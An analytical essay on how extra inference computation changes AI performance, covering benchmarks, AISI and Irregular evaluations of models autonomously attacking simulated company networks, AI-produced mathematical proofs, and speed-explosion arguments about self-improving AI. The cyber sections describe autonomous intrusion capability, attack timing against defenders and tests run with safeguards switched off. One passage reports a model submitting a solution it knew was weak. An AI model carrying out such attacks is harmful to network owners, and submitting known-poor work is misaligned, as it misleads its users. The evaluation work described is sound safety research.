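| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | from about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | from about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | from 5 to 10 million |
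| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | from 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | from 23 to 30 million |

On the lower three benchmarks, one long attempt did better than ten shorter ones until the total budget neared its maximum, because a tenth of a smaller budget wasn't enough to finish the work. This is expected for tasks with long chains of dependent steps. The newest models also gained least from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with a single long attempt even at 10 million tokens.

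The newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, they also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget, but there was little sign of this on the other three benchmarks. Where this pattern holds, giving a weaker and a stronger model the same extra computation leaves the weaker one further behind.

### Cheap models with more computation against a better one

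In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe SELF-POT, the most direct test of whether computation can replace a better model. They gave five cheap models up to four times the budget of a single answer and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, answering once. The 350 tasks covered competition mathematics, programming, workflows in simulated apps, and command-line jobs.

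The cheap models used their extra budgets in three ways. In one, they wrote two answers and kept the first unless the second passed more of the examples supplied with a programming task. In another, they wrote three answers and then judged which was best. Two of the models could also criticise and revise their own answer. Because actions in the app and command-line tasks could have permanent effects, the models compared plans before acting or reviewed their progress along the way.

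DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the cheap models in every domain. The table gives its success rate and its average cost per task at peak prices.

| Domain | Flash, once | Flash, best result with extra budget | Opus 5.5, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60 tasks) | 0.77 ($0.05) | 0.87 ($0.18) | 0.95 ($0.10) |
| Programming (100) | 0.99 ($0.01) | 0.99 ($0.03) | 0.93 ($0.03) |
| App workflows (160) | 0.49 ($0.02) | 0.51 ($0.02) | 0.93 ($0.10) |
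| Command line (30) | 0.10 ($0.31) | 0.10 ($0.36) | 0.43 ($1.93) |

In mathematics, extra computation raised Flash from 46 solved problems to 52, closing about half the gap with Opus, which solved 57. The gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for the study's many comparisons. With the extra computation, Flash cost 70% more than Opus, though at off-peak prices it would have cost slightly less than Opus. If Flash kept gaining at the same rate for each doubling of cost, it would match Opus at about 50 cents a problem, nearly five times what Opus costs.

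Flash did not need extra computation to win in programming, because it scored 0.99 with a single answer. Some of Opus's programs failed because the test machine lacked numpy, a common software library, and with numpy installed Opus also scored 0.99. Extra computation did help other models. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.91 to 0.97 with two answers, but it then cost nearly twice as much as Opus.

In the app workflows, Flash's successes rose from 78 to 82, compared with 148 for Opus. When Flash instead reviewed its own work after every two steps, it succeeded only 55 times. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5, often failed to produce a usable plan or choice. Their results mainly reflect this failure to follow the procedure, and are little evidence of how much better planning would help.

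The method of choosing an answer made a large difference in programming. Each of the five models wrote three programs for each of the 100 tasks, and in 457 of these 500 cases at least one program was right. Yang and colleagues tried different ways of choosing among the same programs:

| Way of choosing | Right answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One answer, no choice needed | 419 |
| The model judges its own three programs | 376 |
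| The same, but keep the first program if the judging fails | 437 |
| Keep the program that passes the most supplied examples | 453 |

Having the model choose among three programs gave worse results than submitting a single program. Most of the drop came from judging stages that returned no usable choice, which left nothing to submit. Testing the programs on the supplied examples instead identified nearly every correct one, and it took less compute because it didn't require running the model again.

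Mathematics problems had no such examples. A judge with the same safeguard got 186 of 292 right, compared with 182 for a majority vote. The models sometimes submitted a wrong answer even though they had also written a right one. Qwen3-Next wrote at least one right answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a right answer to only 30 of those.

A fourfold increase is only two doublings, far less than the thousandfold increases in the chess and Go experiments, so SELF-POT can't show what a very large budget would do. When the two models are closer in ability, eight attempts can be enough for the weaker one to catch up. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a smaller model with eight attempts matched or beat one attempt by the larger Coder-32B, at a lower cost.

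### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A single chain of reasoning can also become too long. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, gave two models between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition mathematics problems. The models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, are fairly small and were far from the best available in 2026. If a model began to finish early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

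R1's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, the accuracy of s1 also fell, from 47.6% to 45.8%. On one counting problem, a model had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, but then changed it to 198 on the grounds that it had counted some cases twice.

These declines are small, since 0.9 points is about half a problem in a set of 60. Zhou and colleagues also report that, from 8,000 tokens onwards, R1 changed 61 answers from right to wrong and only 43 from wrong to right. Those counts imply a much larger decline, a net loss of 18 of the 60 problems, yet R1's accuracy was slightly higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. The evidence that gains run out is therefore much stronger than the evidence that accuracy falls.

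Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted five small models that reason about images and made them answer after every step. Stopping each model at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. The text-only models Qwen3 and InternS1 also moved away from right answers. But stopping a model this way requires already knowing the answer. Interrupting it at every step also gives it many chances to be right, some by luck, so a practical stopping rule would gain less.

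Newer and larger models show less sign of harm from longer reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared effort settings, which control how long a model reasons. Moving GPT-5.5 from its second-highest setting to its highest raised its score by 0.3 points on a set of difficult science questions and by 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.2 lost half a point on a programming benchmark. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Wani and colleagues found that reasoning helped most when each step limited what could come next, and least when a question mainly required remembering facts.

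Claude Opus 5 improved with each increase in effort on the 180 spatial tasks of *Mine Odyssey* (2026). Its success rate rose from 35.0% to 50.6% as it wrote 3.4 times as much, a gain of nearly nine points per doubling of output. The last increase in effort still added almost eight points per doubling, so the relationship between output and success rate was close to log-linear.

Extra reasoning may raise the limit on what a model can solve without removing it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements that place one thing in front of or behind another. At medium and high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains up to length 1,024. At length 2,048, its accuracy at high effort was 94% on the original problems but only 65% on logically equivalent versions.

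These limits appear to conflict with the AISI results. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduced Humanity's Last Exam, found that accuracy peaked at around 16,000 tokens of output. McFadyen and colleagues therefore limited each stretch of reasoning to 16,000 tokens, but their models kept improving as their total output grew far beyond that. This is probably because the models could submit an answer, then refine it or try something quite different. More computation can therefore remain useful even when making a single stretch of reasoning longer no longer helps.

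### When extra attempts can replace a better model

If results can be checked perfectly and failures waste only money, the average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. By this measure, Flash was cheaper than Opus in every part of SELF-POT. A solved mathematics problem cost 7 cents with Flash and 11 cents with Opus, a completed workflow cost 4 cents and 10 cents, and a finished command-line job cost about $3.10 and $4.50. Someone who could check each result, restore the apps or files after a failure and try again might therefore spend less per success with the weaker model.

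These averages make Flash look better than it is, because they treat all tasks as equally hard. Flash may complete half the workflows every time and never complete the other half, in which case retrying would not help. Repeating SELF-POT many times would show how often Flash solves each task, but Yang and colleagues ran each combination only once. In Hex too, extra search could make up for only a limited amount of missing training.

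On some tasks, a model's chance of success is so small that extra attempts add little. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles but only 5.7% of the hardest. Two other models solved none of the hardest, although all the models wrote several times as much on those puzzles as on the easiest. If those two models had no chance of solving them, only a better model or a different method could have helped. But a model with a very small chance would also probably score zero if it made too few attempts.

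Even a very small chance of success can matter if a single success would be dangerous. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt, it needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At Flash's price of about 5 cents for a mathematics problem, those attempts would cost about $35,000, and they could all run at the same time without a faster model. However, the buyer would need a check that passes far fewer than one in a million wrong answers, and couldn't know in advance whether the model's chance was one in a million or zero.

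## Cyber attack tasks: a dangerous capability measured against its budget

Someone who breaks into a computer system usually knows at once that it worked, so hacking has a built-in check that many other tasks lack. Hacking is also a dangerous capability. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level.

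### Short puzzles and simulated networks

AISI has published most of the relevant measurements, using two kinds of test. One is a short puzzle in which a model has to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve hidden text, the "flag", which proves it got in. The easiest puzzles suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest, expert-level ones usually require ten years' experience. No model could solve any expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

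In the longer tests, called cyber ranges, the model attacks a simulated company network. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to finish it, and later raised this to about 20. A second range, with seven steps, imitates an industrial control system. Nobody defends either network during the test.

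### What a larger budget buys

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular, giving models much larger token budgets than usual. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on AISI's puzzles by about the same amount (log-linear scaling). For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

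In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) also found that raising the budget on the two ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model could get this improvement by spending more money, without any technical skill. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

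No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that current models could not complete the whole attack, when the best of them needed roughly another $20 of computation at Opus's price.

Irregular recommends tracking the average cost of a success. This cost is very high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, and it falls as the budget grows. It eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

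### Better models gain more from the same increase

Before November 2025, extra budget seldom changed the results of these tests because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models can use 10 to 50 times the usual budget productively.

McFadyen and colleagues saw two kinds of plateau on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared, levelled off after a limited number of steps, probably because it couldn't do the next ones. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off because it was already completing most of the attack. On the short puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but some of the gains may have been small, because McFadyen and colleagues counted any rate above one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement.

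Results at the same limit of 100 million tokens show how much the model matters. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with AISI's American counterpart, gives these averages for The Last Ones:

| Model | Steps completed out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, free to download) | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | 17 |
| Best US models | 28.5 |

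GLM-5.2 might need about a thousand times more tokens to catch up at 28.5 steps, which would raise the price of a run from $46 to about $46,000. This assumes that extra tokens help it as much as they helped Opus 4.6, which averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. If the 59% gain that Folkerts and colleagues reported was for Opus 4.6, the tenfold increase in tokens added about 5.8 steps. Even this estimate is optimistic, because GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so it might never reach 28.5 steps.

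If a model sometimes succeeds, running it again is a cheaper option. Kimi K3 finished the whole cyber range in one of its ten attempts, while the best models finished it in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true chance of success is 10% per attempt, seven attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert the owner.

### Converting tokens into months of progress

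AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For the best models in its mid-2026 analysis, AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

To convert this into months, we need to know how fast the horizon grows when the budget stays fixed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an estimate from February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes log 7 / log 2, or 2.81, doublings, so the larger budget was worth

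4.7 × 2.81 ≈ 13 months

of progress in models. Someone who paid for 20 times as many tokens got about what they would otherwise have had to wait 13 months for. Spread evenly, each doubling of the budget was worth about three months. In the other direction, a year of better models was worth about a 15-fold increase in budget, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 15.

The calculation doesn't show that a year-old model with 15 times the tokens would match a new one, because it uses the gain that the best models got from a larger budget, and older models got less. AISI gives the example of another recent model, whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same 20-fold increase in tokens. That is a factor of 6, close to the best models' 7, but it added less than three and a half hours to the horizon, while the best models gained 12 hours. Better models and larger budgets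 multiply each other's effect, so whoever has both is much further ahead than the benefit of either alone would suggest.

The 13-month figure is uncertain, partly because the pace of progress depends on the budget. AISI found that the trend for models released in the year before its analysis was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applying that increase to the older estimate would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, making the larger budget worth only about eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the earlier trend even with the small budget.

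AISI had very little data for the long end of the scale. Only six of its puzzles take a person eight hours or more, with few timed human attempts at them, and the longest took 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Leaving any one model out of the February estimate matters little by comparison, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts the answer between 11.5 and 14 months.

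METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, finds similar growth in software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts METR's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, a sevenfold longer horizon would take about ten months. But a more basic difficulty, raised in a July note from METR (2026), is that no single number describes what a model can do if its score keeps rising with more tokens. Evaluators have usually tried to give a model enough tokens for its score to level off, and then reported that score.

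### How many tokens a week of work takes

Tasks that take people longer need more tokens. For 78 of its own puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. Tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, a 40-hour task would need 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

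AISI also gives rounder figures, which imply much faster growth. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A thousandfold rise between an hour and a week doesn't fit an exponent of 1 or less. It would fit if the exponent applied the other way round, so that human time grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.7. If a one-minute task took 14,000 tokens, an hour-long task would then take about 5 million and a 40-hour week nearly a billion. It isn't clear which reading is right, because AISI had not yet published the full analysis.

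Individual examples don't settle how many tokens longer tasks need either. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and a model has finished it using more than 30 million tokens. If token use grows with task length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, a 40-hour task would need only about 50 to 60 million. But on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

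At Opus's price of about 85 cents per million tokens, 50 million to a billion tokens would cost about $40 to $850. Even several billion would cost no more than a few thousand dollars, which an expert might charge for the same week. So the price of computation is unlikely to prevent an attack of this length, provided the model can use the tokens effectively.

A fixed token budget also hides ability on the longest tasks first, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a week-long task gets the same score as one that could not start it.

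### Why hacking rewards persistence

A model attacking a computer gets reliable feedback within seconds of each attempt. A wrong guess usually takes only a few tokens, and the model can use what it learned in the next attempt. In its tests, AISI also told the model whether it had completed the task, so the model never stopped early because it wrongly judged the task complete.

Software engineering has some of the same advantages, but extra tokens have helped less there. In February 2026, METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from its usual 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed. If the horizon had responded as the one in AISI's cyber tests did, it would have grown about two and a half times. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found almost no gain from nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro.

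Part of the explanation may be that the model stopped before it ran out of tokens. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks prompts telling models not to give up early might help moderately. The result was also preliminary and concerned only one model, released in November 2025. It is a reason to be cautious about applying the cyber figures to other work, but only weak evidence that software tasks in general have stopped benefiting from larger budgets.

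There may be a similar difference between one long run and many shorter ones. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr observes that performance in a single attempt typically levels off, even when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, while many shorter independent attempts can keep adding successes. Making many attempts suits hacking particularly well because it is easy to tell when a break-in has succeeded.

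Defensive work often lacks such a clear signal. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared a set of attack puzzles with a defensive exercise for security analysts. On the puzzles, success rose with the money and tokens used. On the defensive exercise, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better.

Judging what a search has found can also take more work than the search. When AISI used models to look for flaws in its own environment for running AI agents, one model found a serious weakness for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Analysing the source code was easy to set up, but only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the noise, and this method took more human time than any other. A thousand times more computation would have produced more reports without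 adding engineers to read them.

### Harder targets in late 2026

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a route that its designers planted. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, describes a much harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. The results came from three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
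|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every run | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, within the limit AISI was already using for The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

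This is strong evidence that better models matter. Sol failed every time, and running it faster with the same number of tokens would not have changed the outcome. The newer Astra model did the same job as its predecessor in about a third of the time and for about 40% of the cost. We can't rule out that Sol would have succeeded with a vastly larger budget, but nothing in the results suggests it was close.

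Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network ran automated security software, but no person or AI responded to the attack. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, so it resembles few real company networks. However, according to Zorz, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

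Tests on real products show a large but less complete improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges based on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that Sol had missed. Its successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. Neither model has solved the elite challenges so far.

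### Less time to respond

Whether a model uses its 73 million tokens in an hour or a month makes no difference to its result in a test with no defenders, but it could matter a great deal in a real attack. Suppose an attack starts at 6 p.m. on a Monday, and the security staff work ordinary office hours. At GPT-6 Astra's median time, the attack finishes on Wednesday afternoon, after the staff have had all of Tuesday and Wednesday morning to notice it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, it finishes at about 9:30 a.m. on Tuesday, soon after the staff arrive. At the speed of that model's fastest run, it finishes before midnight on Monday.

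Faster hardware could have a similar effect without any improvement in the model. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster than normal. If the whole attack sped up by that much, the median would fall from 42.6 hours to 5.3, well below the newer model's 15.4. The actual saving would be smaller, by Amdahl's law, because the model also waits for tools and other computers to respond.

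Serial speed matters even more for longer attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra processed about 1,300 tokens a second on Zero Energy, counting both input and output. At that rate, a billion-token task would take about nine days. If the steps depend on one another, running more copies of the model wouldn't shorten the attack much. A faster model would shorten it, leaving defenders fewer days to find the intruder.

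Defenders can use fast models too. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that a system under active attack may have to repair itself faster than any person could, and suggests using AI agents. Whether this would cancel the attacker's advantage is unknown, because AISI's published tests don't yet include defenders who fight back, though AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. Meanwhile, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess now how well they could withstand an attack (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

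They also have a limited time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. At three months of progress per doubling of budget, 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens could close that gap, if the open model used them as well as the best models do. The extra tokens would be affordable, since a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a seventieth of the price of Opus 4.5. The two models performed about equally on the short puzzles. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek did worse than even Sonnet 4.5, so its cheap tokens were much less useful in a long attack.

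## Research done at machine speed: mathematics and AI development

Speed lets an attacker finish the same attack sooner, but it might help an AI researcher much more, because the research could produce a faster researcher, which would then do the next round in less time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put this argument, now known as the speed explosion, into equations in a 1985 paper on the time scale of artificial intelligence.

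### Two years, then one, then six months

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a simple version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Human-level AIs then take over the design work, running on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process before then.

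In a speed explosion, machines get faster but no more intelligent. Chalmers distinguishes this from the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. He thinks the two would work well together. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, the tenth would be about 1,000 times as fast as the original and 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming intelligence can be measured in units.

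Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks whether minds running a million times faster than ours would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. Yudkowsky treats the size of speed's effect as a question about returns, meaning how much extra ability a given amount of thinking produces when it is used to improve thinking.

The four-year sum holds only if each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last and requires nothing but thought. Mathematics nearly meets the second condition, since a mathematician needs little besides time to think. If speed can produce a missing insight in any field, it should do so in mathematics.

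### What the proofs of late 2026 needed

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but the conjecture is that they can't stay focused for long, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder than at its peak. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central conjectures, Kakeya and Stein's restriction conjecture. Before that, people had proved local smoothing only in two dimensions, in 2019, and Kakeya only up to three, in 2025.

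*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the announcement, reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day. For comparison, the mathematician Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent about eleven years putting his proof of the Kepler conjecture into computer-checkable form. The crucial step in the new proof was an auxiliary equation that the model constructed for it, which looks like a new idea in the ordinary sense.

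The same release disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT needs exponential time. This means that for any base above 1, some algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in about that base to the power n steps. A millionfold speed-up would let a method that takes 1.01ⁿ steps handle nearly 1,400 more variables, compared with about 48 more for the (4/3)ⁿ method. As 杨 notes, finding usable algorithms of this kind will take a lot more work, and their overheads might make them useless in practice. Still, an AI has proved there is much more room for algorithmic insight than researchers had assumed in hundreds of papers.

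OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls these manuscripts "raw research data". The company recruited outside experts to organise groups that would work out what the proofs mean.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November, is much harder to read. Alpöge worked with Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed. Alpöge also attempted a version for human readers, which exceeded 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".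 At two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work.

Claude needed both trained judgement and speed to produce the 17-million-line Lean proof. Even if there had been only two plausible ways to write each line, a blind search would have faced 2 to the power 17 million possibilities, far too many for any increase in speed to help. Trained judgement must therefore have guided almost every step. But a person writing one line a minute, working normal hours, would need about 140 years just to write the proof down.

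There may be another kind of proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI, and other mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, it would be nearly 300 times shorter than Alpöge's readable version, and speed would have let Claude take a route too long for any human to work through, in place of a better idea that someone else had.

Williams reports that Alpöge's proof is so far too long, too broad and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people value problems like this one partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or else a new connection between distant areas. Experts have already worked through an AI proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros only near the edge of the region where they might lie, according to Quanta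 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called the proof's implications "staggering".

The best figures for computation come from an earlier attempt. Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, drawing on decades of human work. The web summary *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the run used 60 sub-agents and 31 million tokens over several days.

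A person typing 40 words a minute would need nearly five working years to write 31 million tokens. At 54 tokens a second, a single copy would take 6.6 days, and 60 copies sharing the work evenly would take under three hours. The run took days, so either much of the reasoning was sequential or the agents spent a lot of their time on things other than writing.

None of this separates speed from quality. Claude went from a failed attempt to a full proof in about three months, and in that time the model, the computation and Alpöge's guidance could all have changed. A cleaner test would be to give a model from early 2026 a thousand times as much computation and see whether it found the same proofs. The AISI cyber results suggest that the older model would gain less from the extra computation than a newer one would, though those results are for a different task.

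### Ten billion billion elliptic curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a case where computation grew enormously while the main idea stayed the same. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent solutions, in fractions, needed to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank has a maximum.

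In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a way to slice a complicated surface into infinitely many elliptic curves, each with a rank of at least 17. He sifted through millions of them for promising cases and found one with a rank of at least 28, beating the previous record of 24. Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* reports that around 2019 Zev Klagsbrun wrote much faster code, and the two of them searched tens of trillions of curves from the same slicing, at least a million times as many as Elkies had sifted, without breaking the record. Some years later they stumbled on a different way to slice the surface, ran the same fast code on the new curves, and found one with a rank of at least 29.

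In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the record in days, after mathematicians had spent years on the search. By November the record was 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimated that he and others had searched about 10¹⁹ curves, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*.

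That is roughly a million times as many as Klagsbrun's tens of trillions, and it raised the rank by three, so each additional rank took about a hundredfold increase. The searchers have found thousands of curves with ranks of at least 30 or 31 but only three with at least 32, so finding a curve of rank 33 could easily take a search hundreds of times larger.

All the new curves come from Elkies's technique. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that the records rely on a geometric object that a human built twenty years ago. Li has found several other surfaces since August that work about as well as Elkies's, but they add places to search without changing the method. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks that saying anything about a maximum would take "some kind of genuine new idea". After the August announcements,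 his collaborator Lewis Combes half-expected a new record every week, which would have been a sign that somebody had a secret general method, but the weekly records didn't come.

Within a few months, AI produced new ideas for one set of problems and relied mostly on brute force for another. The rank search may have received less effort, or it may lack the feedback that was available for the proofs. A model can use a proof checker to test whether an argument is valid at every step, and a partial argument is often a sign of progress. But a curve of rank 31 gives little indication of how to prove anything about all curves.

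### When the researcher has to wait

AI development doesn't consist only of thinking. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to see if it works, and a large training run takes months. Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster, applies directly. If a fifth of the time goes on waiting for experiments, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster speeds up the whole job by

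1 / (0.2 + 0.8/1,000) = 4.98

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 1,000× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Thorstad takes the same reasoning from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and uses it to argue against the intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, so a single bottleneck is enough to limit the gain.

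Adding waiting time to Chalmers's calculation removes the date at which speed becomes infinite. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes 1.6 years of thinking and 0.4 years of waiting, and that each doubling halves the thinking time but not the waiting time. The first doubling still takes two years, the second takes 1.2, the third 0.8, and later ones approach 0.4. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take about seven years, compared with four in the original calculation and twenty at the human pace. A bottleneck of this size turns the explosion into very fast exponential growth, which would do little to ease worries about the result.

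Faster chips might also shorten the wait for experiments that run on them. The wait wouldn't shrink if the extra speed came from hardware that only runs finished models, such as the special chips behind OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, or if the delay came from building a factory.

### If ideas get harder to find

Even without any waiting, each improvement might take more thought than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that faster or cleverer researchers would still face diminishing returns, because these come from the problem rather than the researcher.

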